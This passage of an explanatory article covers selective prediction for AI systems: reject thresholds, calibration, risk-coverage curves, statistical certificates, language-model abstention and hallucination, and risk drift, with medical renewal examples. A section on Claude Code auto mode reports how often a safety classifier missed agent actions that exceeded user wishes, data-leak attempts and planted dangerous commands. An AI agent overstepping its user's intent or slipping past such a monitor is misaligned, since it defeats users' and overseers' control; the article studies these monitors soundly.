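Yu and colleagues also weight different errors differently. In their example, a model predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. A missed warm day is weighted 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm 3 times as heavily. With a perfect reviewer, the gate should refer a prediction of "safe" if its chance of error is above 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only if it is above 33%. When reviewers have time for only a fixed number of cases, they should get the ones in which a referral reduces the expected loss the most.

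### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule needs the true probability of error, but a gate has only an estimate. A model is *calibrated* if its estimates match what happens, so that it errs on 1% of the cases where it estimates a 1% chance of error. Suppose that a model estimates a 0.5% chance of error for each of 1,000 renewals, but the true rate is 3%. The gate admits them all, because it estimates an expected cost of 2.5 units each, compared with 5 units for a referral. The AI then makes about 30 errors instead of the predicted 5. These cost 15,000 units, while referring every case would have cost 5,000.

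A model that overestimates risk wastes money on unnecessary referrals. If it estimates a rate of 2% for 1,000 cases and the true rate is 0.2%, the gate spends 5,000 units on referrals to avoid about 1,000 units of harm.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each image class. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that queries clinical databases. The agent's designers calibrate its estimates before applying a threshold, because Chow's rule is "only optimal for honest probabilities".

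Many wrong estimates still lead to the right decision, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. If a model estimates 0.01% and the truth is 0.5%, the estimate is off by a factor of 50, but both numbers are below a 1% threshold, so the gate's decision is the same.

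Operators may also struggle to put a number on how bad an error is. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that this depends on the field and on people's preferences, and that a wrong number skews the threshold. A common alternative is to set a limit on selective risk and admit as many cases as possible within it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best gate then has the same form as Chow's and admits each case whose own probability of error is below some threshold.

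That threshold can be well above the limit, however, because the limit applies only to the average. If 900 cases have a 0.5% chance of error and 100 cases have a 5% chance, a gate can admit all 1,000 and stay within a 1% limit, since the expected number of errors is 4.5 + 5 = 9.5. The 100 riskier cases would account for more than half of the expected errors, and Chow's rule with a 1% threshold would have referred all of them. Selective risk can therefore be low even when there are many gate misses.

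### The risk-coverage curve

A stricter threshold usually lowers selective risk but reduces coverage. To plot this trade-off, an engineer admits the test cases one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the selective risk at each step. The invented example below has ten cases, of which the AI gets seven right. The last column shows what the selective risk would be if the scores had ranked all seven correct cases first.

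| Case | Score | AI's decision | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.97 | Wrong | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.95 | Right | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.93 | Right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.90 | Right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.86 | Right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.80 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
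| 9 | 0.71 | Right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The curve plots selective risk against coverage. It starts at zero and jumps to 33% when the gate admits the third case, which the AI gets wrong. It falls to 14% at 70% coverage as the gate admits more cases the AI gets right, then rises to 25%, dips to 22% and ends at 30%, the AI's error rate on all cases.

In this example, a stricter gate can be worse. Cutting coverage from 70% to 30% would more than double the selective risk, from one error in seven admitted cases to one in three, because the confident error would still be admitted. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) warns that selective models can make some wrong predictions with high confidence while skipping correct ones that have low confidence.

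Perfect ordering would keep selective risk at zero up to 70% coverage, after which only errors are left to admit. Even a perfect gate therefore has to refer some cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the AI errs on a share *μ* of all cases and the limit on selective risk is *α*, the gate must refer at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of them. In the table *μ* is 30%, so a limit of 12.5% means referring at least 0.175/0.875 = 20% of cases, which matches the last column at 80% coverage. Kotte applies the formula to language models that pick out names in text. With a limit of 10%, a large model with an error rate of 24% must refer at least 15.6% of its cases, and a small one with an error rate of 42% must refer at least 35.6%. Real gates have to refer more than this, because their scores put some errors ahead of correct answers.

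### Why ranking matters more than calibration

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would lower the third case from 0.97 to 0.94, but that case would still come third, and the gate would admit the same cases at each level of coverage. Heng and Soh prove that the best possible score remains optimal after any change that keeps the order. Recalibration usually makes this kind of change, so it can correct an inflated confidence of 97% to an accurate 80% without moving any errors further down the list.

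Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a real selective classifier falls short of a perfect one. Their gap is the accuracy with perfect ordering minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. In the table, it is 33 percentage points at 30% coverage and zero at 90%. They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

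gap ≤ irreducible noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + residual slack.

Irreducible noise is the error that would remain on admitted cases even under the best possible decision rule, because the input lacks the information needed to determine the right answer. For example, a better model could not detect silent kidney failure from Doctronic's interview, but a blood test could.

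Approximation error is how much worse the model performs on admitted cases than the best possible rule would. It is large when the model is too simple to capture the patterns in the data. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on images, more powerful networks came closer to the ideal curve.

Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the gate admits the wrong cases. Suppose a gate admits 60% of cases and the AI has an average 98.8% chance of being right on them. If the average for the best 60% would have been 99.5%, the ranking error is 0.7 percentage points.

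Statistical noise comes from testing on a limited number of cases. It shrinks with the square root of that number, so testing on four times as many cases halves it. Residual slack covers imperfect training and any difference between the test cases and those the system is later used on.

Recalibration that keeps cases in the same order doesn't change the ranking error or the gap. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a network, made the confidence scores much more accurate but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the cases. Recalibrating by grouping scores into a few bins can make selection worse, because many cases get the same score and the gate can only choose among them at random.

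Operators can test for ranking error by training a second model to predict the AI's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the AI's own confidence does, the gate's ordering of cases could be improved. The five-term formula gives only an upper bound on the gap, so its terms don't divide the gap into exact shares. A larger model can also shrink several terms at once. Like selective risk, the formula ignores how serious each error is.

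Ranking errors better does not always lower a gate's cost either. In their study of river temperatures, Yu and colleagues combined six signs of uncertainty into a new score. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the gate that used the new score cost 0.567 units a day, where one unit is the cost of a review, while Chow's rule with plain confidence cost 0.416. The new gate sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and the remaining errors also cost slightly more.

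The likely reason is that the new score had to be accurate near a threshold of 1%, and its training data contained only about 100 errors. The result also varied with the underlying model, and the new score beat plain confidence on six of 12 models.

The two findings are compatible. Ranking determines which combinations of coverage and selective risk a gate can reach, and calibration determines whether a threshold derived from costs achieves the intended combination. Operators who choose the threshold using labelled test cases need only the ranking.

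### How to prove a limit on selective risk

A threshold can look safe on past data by luck. Kotte found that rules of thumb for abstention exceeded the chosen limit in 7.5 to 12.5% of the settings he tested. A *finite-sample certificate* is a guarantee that accounts for this luck.

To obtain a guarantee, the operators first freeze the whole system, including the model, the score and the threshold. They then draw labelled cases at random from the population the gate will serve, leaving out any they used to build the system. They run the gate on these cases and count the errors among the ones it admits.

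If the true selective risk were exactly at the limit *α*, the number of errors among *n* admitted cases would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The system passes if a count as low as the observed one, *k*, would then be improbable:

P(Bin(*n*, *α*) ≤ *k*) ≤ *δ*.

Here *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of passing a system whose error rate exceeds the limit. If *δ* is 5% and the limit is 10%, a system must complete 29 cases without an error to pass. A system that errs 10% of the time would do so with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, whereas for 28 cases the probability is 5.2%, which is too high. With a limit of 1%, a system must complete 299 cases without an error.

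A pass mark for the observed rate is much weaker than a certificate for the true rate. Legion Health's first pass mark in Utah, for instance, allows four disagreements in 250 requests, but the true rate could then be as high as 3.6% at the same 5% level. To certify that the true rate is below 2%, Legion could have at most one disagreement in 250 requests.

Operators usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage, but trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen this way as a separate statistical question. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which certifies a system for checking mathematical arguments, offers two solutions. Operators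 can divide *δ* by the number of thresholds, or choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it on a fresh set. With 20 thresholds, the first method requires each to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the minimum number of error-free cases for a 10% limit from 29 to 57. The second method keeps *δ* at 5% but uses more cases because it needs two sets.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the penalty by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most *δ*, however many thresholds follow.

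### How many cases a certificate takes

A system that meets the limit can still fail the test by chance, so operators need enough cases to give it a good chance of passing. Priye and colleagues calculate how many for a target precision of 90%, which means a selective risk of at most 10%. If the true selective risk is 5%, testing on 179 admitted cases gives the system an 80% chance of passing, which requires making at most 11 errors.

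Operators may want a separate certificate for each group of cases, much as Utah now counts each medication group separately. Separate certificates require more cases, because the chance of a false pass across all the tests together has to stay within 5%.

| True selective risk | Groups certified together | Admitted cases needed per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5% | 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
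| 5% | 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 5% | 500 | 600 | 300,000 |
| 9% | 50 | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of cases needed depends less on the number of groups than on how close the true error rate is to the limit. With fifty groups and a 10% limit, raising the true rate from 5% to 9% increases the requirement from 450 cases per group to 13,407. The requirement grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin between the true rate and the limit, so a margin one-fifth as wide takes at least 25 times as many cases.

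If Doctronic's 91% agreement rate from phase one is its true rate, Utah would need more than 5,000 reviewed renewals for an 80% chance of certifying even 90% agreement. The 250 prescriptions that Utah requires per medication group would be plenty to certify 90% for a system that almost never errs, but far too few for one whose true rate is 91%.

Operators who can't collect more cases can make the gate stricter, but this lowers coverage. Priye and colleagues tested a language model that chooses which software tool to call and is right 83% of the time overall. They could certify a gate that admitted every case at 70% precision, but only 79% of cases at 80% precision and 17% at 90%. When they certified four types of tool separately at 90%, coverage fell to 9%. A system for moderating online comments, which was right 89% of the time, kept 97% coverage at 90% precision. Even 90% precision allows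 one error in every ten admitted cases, which would be far too many for most medical uses.

A gate that refers almost every case can meet nearly any limit on selective risk. In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) therefore certify a minimum coverage and a minimum overall benefit as well as a maximum risk. If no threshold meets the requirements, their procedure returns no certificate. A gate with high coverage can still treat some groups unfairly. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can deliberately lower a model's confidence for chosen groups, denying them service while the model's overall accuracy stays high.

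### What a certificate covers

With *δ* at 5%, an unsafe system has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If a company tested 100 systems that were all just over the limit, about five would pass, all of them unsafe. The certificate is much more convincing when there was already good reason to expect the system to pass.

A certificate also limits only the average error rate among admitted cases, so it is no guarantee for any one patient. Yu and Liu's method lets operators replace the error count with a graded harm score, but they have to set a maximum for the harm a single case can do.

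The labels also have to be right. If the reviewing physician sees only what the AI wrote down, both may miss that a patient's kidneys are failing, and the case will count as correct. The binomial test also requires the cases to be independent. Many Doctronic users come back almost at once for a second or third drug, and an AI that misunderstands a patient's health could get all of that patient's renewals wrong. 250 prescriptions would then provide less evidence than if each were for a different patient.

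*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* certifies the complete frozen pipeline, from producing candidate answers to selecting which ones to accept. A company therefore needs a new certificate after any change to the system, including replacing the language model, rewording its instructions or lowering the threshold.

Above all, deployment cases must come from the same population as the test cases. The binomial calculation uses only the test results, so it cannot detect later changes in the population. Priye and colleagues limit all their guarantees to the population they tested, and the precision of their certified gates fell below target when they changed the mix of cases. Yu and Liu likewise claim no protection against such changes. A certificate based on Utah's phase-one renewals would cover later patients only if they resembled the early ones, and Doctronic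 hopes to reach many more people than the first few hundred who signed up.

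## Whether language models know when not to answer

Selective prediction needs a score that ranks an AI's likely errors below its likely successes. In Utah's pilot and many other deployments, a language model supplies that score or decides when to stop, so P2 depends on how well the model can separate its errors from its correct answers. Operators can read the probabilities it computes, ask how confident it is, compare several of its answers to the same question or train it to abstain. These methods can all detect uncertainty, but they are much worse at catching a mistake the model makes every time.

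The problem predates today's chatbots. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested a question-answering model on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions and let it abstain. The model's own probabilities were a poor guide to when it should abstain, because it was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. A gate that used those probabilities could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. Using a separate model trained to predict the first one's errors raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy.

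### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter is a direct measure of confidence. For longer answers, probability is a weaker measure because it also depends on how predictable the wording is. A model can state the same fact in many ways, and the probability is split among them.

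Training can also distort a model's probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this stage and less so afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes overconfidence partly to fine-tuning that sharpens the probabilities and to training on human feedback that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Such a reward can also raise a model's confidence in wrong answers relative to correct ones, which harms a gate more than inflated scores do.

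If a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, it may assign the false answer a very high probability. A gate based on token probabilities would then admit that case before most others.

### Stated confidence

Operators can also ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, even when the company that runs it hides the token probabilities. But the model generates that rating as text, so the number depends heavily on what training has rewarded.

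In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different reward. To compare the copies fairly, they looked only at questions that all three answered correctly or all three answered wrongly.

| What the training rewarded | Average stated confidence when right | Average stated confidence when wrong |
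|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correct answers and calibrated confidence | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Ranking correct answers above wrong ones | 0.89 | 0.52 |

With the first reward, the model's stated confidence was almost useless to a gate. With the second, confidence closely matched accuracy on average but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Only the third reward produced a large gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Wrong answers still had an average confidence of 0.52, so many of them could have had high stated confidence, and a model that has learned something false will not necessarily report low confidence in it.

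### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question several times and abstain if the answers differ. This works best against confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation as answering without enough knowledge, so that the answers are arbitrary and can change from one attempt to the next. For example, a model that gives three different birthdays for the same person probably hasn't learned the correct date.

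Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple abstention rule on 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The published scores imply the following results.

| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with agreement check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with agreement check |
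|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already declined about a third of the questions without it. The remaining errors were mostly those the model made twice. With the check, GPT-5 answered about 56% of the questions and was wrong on a quarter of those. Asking it a third or fourth time would catch some more of the answers that change between attempts, but not the errors it repeats every time.

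### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever a model has any chance of being right. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions would gain about 200 points by always guessing and none by always abstaining. Guessing would also produce about 800 errors, which the score would not show.

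A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If *p* is the chance of being right and a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score from guessing is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is above zero only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A guess with a 20% chance would earn 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average. This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 4, so the model should abstain when its chance of error is above 1/4.

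Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. In the 2026 paper's example of the consequences, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini on the same factual questions, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The agreement check similarly lowered the accuracy of all four models in the table above, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject the check.

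Invented answers can come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as well as from bad scoring. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that has only been pretrained should invent facts at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can correct this by teaching the model to abstain, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that such errors are inevitable.

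The scoring argument explains incentives convincingly, but leaderboards influence training only indirectly, and developers can reward abstention whatever the popular tests measure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself so a model can adjust to the stakes. In their 2026 experiment, models abstained more when the stated stakes were higher, and the agreement check now improved every model's score. But without that check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. At least for these models, telling the AI to answer only when it is 90% sure did not make it a reliable gate.

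### Unanswerable questions and AbstentionBench

A gate has to detect questions that nobody could answer from the information given, as well as those whose answers the model might not know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. It sorts the unanswerable questions into six overlapping kinds, shown here with invented examples.

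| Kind of question | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | There is no agreed answer | How many people will take statins in 2100? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why do antibiotics cure colds? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who runs the health department now? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal values | Is a longer life worth daily nausea? |
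| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | Is this dose right for my dog? (weight not given) |
| Underspecified intent | The request itself is unclear | Can I take the other one? |

AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Its main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. The models did not usually abstain when they should have answered, so their main fault was answering too often.

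Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, with the models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. On questions with missing information, the reasoning models often invented the missing fact and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Similar tests on o1 gave mixed results.

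The reasoning often contained signs of doubt that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have an internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. This is mildly encouraging because a gate could check the reasoning for doubt. But when Kirichenko and colleagues did this, they also flagged more questions that the model should have answered. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly increasing needless abstentions.

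AbstentionBench also provides some evidence for the scoring argument. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Abstention mostly improved in the first two stages, then got worse in the last one, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. They suspect that this reward teaches models to give definite answers, but they did not test this by training a model with a different reward.

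The most relevant category for Utah's renewals is underspecified context. If a patient on metformin hasn't had a kidney test, the AI's confidence is meaningful only if it has noticed that the result is missing. AbstentionBench may overstate how well models would work as gates, because it counts an answer with suitable caveats as an abstention, and a caveat in the notes does not stop a prescription. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders only 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

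### Training a model to rank its own errors

Luo and colleagues tried to correct the reward. Their method scores a model on the area under its risk-coverage curve, its selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. During training, they sort a batch of answers by stated confidence and give each answer a weight that rises with its rank. The model's reward goes up by that weight if the answer is correct and down by the same amount if it is wrong.

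In a batch of three answers, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the least confident answer, 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 to the next, and 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.83 to the most confident. An error in the most confident answer therefore counts more than five times as much as one in the least confident, and the model does best by giving its errors low confidence. The actual batches contained 1,536 answers.

The method worked well on questions like those in training. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the most confident 10% of answers were 66.0% accurate, compared with 45.5% after training for correctness alone and 53.5% after training for correctness and calibration. For the most confident half of answers, the three figures were 57.2%, 41.8% and 50.4%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the method was still best, with 62.0% accuracy on the most confident 10%, but the original model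 had already reached 59.1%. Training for correctness alone lowered this to 52.6%.

On medical questions, these models are far from a usable gate. Luo and colleagues tested the models trained on HotPotQA on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, without further training. When they answered every question, all of the models were 57 to 59% accurate. The researchers then used 1,272 questions to choose a confidence threshold for reaching 75% accuracy, and tested it on another 1,273. The ranking-trained model answered only 3.0% of the test questions, with 78.9% accuracy. The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% and missed the target, with 72.2% accuracy. No threshold brought the model trained only for correctness above 66.6%.

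These percentages correspond to 8 errors in 38 answers and 5 errors in 18. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% would make 8 or fewer errors in 38 answers about 36% of the time, so the result could not support a certificate. It still suggests that a better reward helps, because two of the models had almost the same knowledge to draw on and only one met the target. Larger models would probably answer a much larger share of the questions, as Luo and colleagues expect. Their method also needs answers that a program can check, which excludes open-ended conversations like Doctronic's interview.

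### Where abstention stands now

Current models are much better than earlier ones at admitting that they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual questions whose main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy.

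The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It estimates how often a model answers instead of declining when it lacks the correct answer. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model on the original questions. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on the new questions is 4%.

Models that answer more questions correctly are not necessarily more likely to decline the ones they can't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but its scores imply that it gives wrong answers to about two-thirds of the remaining questions. The figures below are calculated from the published scores and rounded. The last column counts every response that was neither right nor wrong as a refusal, although some were partial answers.

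| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

If each model's choice to answer or decline served as the gate, Gemini 4 Carbon would answer 63% of these questions (its coverage) and get about 7% of those wrong (its selective risk). Claude Fable 5.1 would answer 90% and get 24% of those wrong. This does not prove that Gemini is better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong, because each pair of figures is only one point on a risk-coverage curve. Fable might do as well if its developers made it decline more often. The questions are also deliberately difficult, so these error rates do not predict how often either model would be wrong on routine cases.

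Language models can differ widely in how often they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models classified the nonexistent species in 34% of responses, and individual rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, while the much larger GPT-5 classified about 2.5%. Because every species was invented, a model could get a perfect score by always answering "NA", so the test measures how readily models abstain but not whether they can tell when they should.

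These results suggest that training can greatly reduce models' failure to abstain when they don't know a fact. The evidence on missing context is older and weaker. AbstentionBench tested models from the time of GPT-4o and o1, and their failures on incomplete questions may no longer be typical. But the questions in AA-Omniscience have known answers, so a high score is not evidence that a model would notice a missing blood test.

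### A second model as the gate

A company can have another model check a model's work instead of trusting the model to judge itself. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. In "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions without asking the user. Anthropic published a first set of error rates in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, and more in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* in August 2026.

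| Published | Test cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| March | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| March | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| August | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | Missed 11% |
| August | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Missed 7%, down from 12% before fixes |

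The 17% figure is the closest to the gate's miss rate in actual use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In the August study, paid human testers missed 86.4% of the same planted commands, so the classifier was a far better gate than an inattentive person.

A second model's usefulness depends on how often it misses the errors the first model actually makes. If both misread the same instruction, or both lack the same laboratory result, the second will approve the cases it should stop. Anthropic's classifier missed real oversteps by the company's agents at about three times the rate it missed artificial data leaks. Shared misunderstandings could explain part of this difference, although the two sets contain different kinds of action and the set of real oversteps is small.

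In the August study, the commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for the human testers too. The testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the 89% that the classifier stopped alone.

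Two language models may have even more errors in common, since they often learn from similar text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

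Buying the second model from another company may therefore add less protection than it seems to. It may be more useful to give the gate some information that the first model doesn't have, as COBIx's designers did with the endoscopy findings.

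## Cases whose risk changes after they are admitted

P3 requires an admitted case to stay low-risk until the AI's part in it is over. That part may last a few seconds, as when the AI answers a factual question, or years, as when it handles a patient's renewals of a blood thinner. Error rates and certificates cannot show whether P3 holds, because they are based on what was true when the AI made each decision.

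### Changed, misjudged or unreported

An admitted case can end badly for reasons other than a change in its risk. Suppose an AI renews a patient's lisinopril every month from January, and in April a doctor finds that her kidneys are failing. Her kidneys may have been healthy in January and failed later, which is risk drift. They may already have been failing in January, which makes the first renewal a gate miss. Or a hospital may have found the problem in February and stopped the drug, but the renewal service never received that information.

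| What happened | What would help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Her kidneys failed after the first renewal | A recheck with a new blood test | A stricter gate in January |
| Her kidneys were already failing | A blood test before the first renewal | Asking her the same questions again |
| A hospital knew, but the service did not | A link that sends the hospital's decision to the service | A better AI with the same information |

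Operators can rarely tell from the bad outcome alone which explanation is right. They need a record of the information the gate used for each decision, and someone has to find out what was true at the time. Otherwise they may choose the wrong remedy, such as a monthly interview that could never have revealed the problem.

Risk can also change while the patient's health stays the same. Each factor in the earlier formula, *p* × *u* × *s*, can rise separately. A new painkiller that interacts with the tablets makes an error more likely. If the patient moves away from the doctor who knew her, an error is more likely to go uncorrected. If she becomes pregnant, the same error does more harm.

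### The arithmetic of rechecks

Suppose that each month 2% of the admitted cases that are still low-risk stop being low-risk. After *t* months without rechecks, the share that has changed is

1 − 0.98^*t*,

which is 21.5% after a year. It is less than 12 × 2% = 24% because the 2% applies to a shrinking group.

A perfect recheck every three months would find all the changed cases and send them to people. The share of the AI's cases that had changed would then rise from zero to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% before each recheck. Out of 1,000 admitted cases, about 215 would change within the year with or without rechecks, but rechecks would shorten the time the AI spends handling them after they change. That time would total about 1,340 case-months without rechecks and about 330 with perfect quarterly rechecks.

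Real rechecks miss some changes. The table gives the share of changed cases among those the AI still handles, just before any recheck due that month. The recheck catches 70% of changes in both of the last two columns, but for different reasons.

| Months since admission | No rechecks | Perfect rechecks | 70% caught, misses by chance | 70% caught, always the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
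| 3 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| 24 | 38.4% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 18.8% |

If a reviewer misses a change by chance, the next recheck has another 70% chance of catching it, and the share levels off at about 8.4%. The last column shows what happens if 30% of changes leave no trace in the information the recheck uses. Later rechecks can't find those cases, so they build up.

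Repeating the gate's questions may not catch cases that it misjudged at the start. If the gate admitted ten patients with silent kidney failure because it had no blood test results, a second interview with the same questions would probably admit all ten again. Their files would then contain two reassuring results instead of one, which might make a doctor less likely to order blood tests.

The 2% rate is invented, and real changes are unlikely to happen so evenly. Many follow an event such as a hospital stay or a new prescription, so rechecking after each such event could catch more changes than rechecking on fixed dates. The right interval also depends on how soon harm follows a change. Rechecking after three months may be soon enough to notice thinning bones, but a car approaching a closed lane needs a recheck within seconds.

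### Low-risk pregnancies

Maternity care provides a large test, from before AI, of how often low-risk predictions hold. Clinicians use a pregnant woman's risk factors to help decide where she should give birth. In *Unexpected complications of low-risk pregnancies in the United States*, Danilack and colleagues (2015) studied birth certificates from 2011 through 2013. They classed a pregnancy as low-risk if it had no risk factor among 19 demographic, medical and pregnancy characteristics, then counted 21 kinds of complication during and after the birth.

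Of 10,458,616 pregnancies, 38% were classified as low-risk. Of these, 29% had at least one unexpected complication, compared with 57% of the high-risk pregnancies. The classification was informative, since the low-risk group had about half the complication rate. But the low-risk group still included about 1.15 million pregnancies with a complication, about a quarter of all those that had one.

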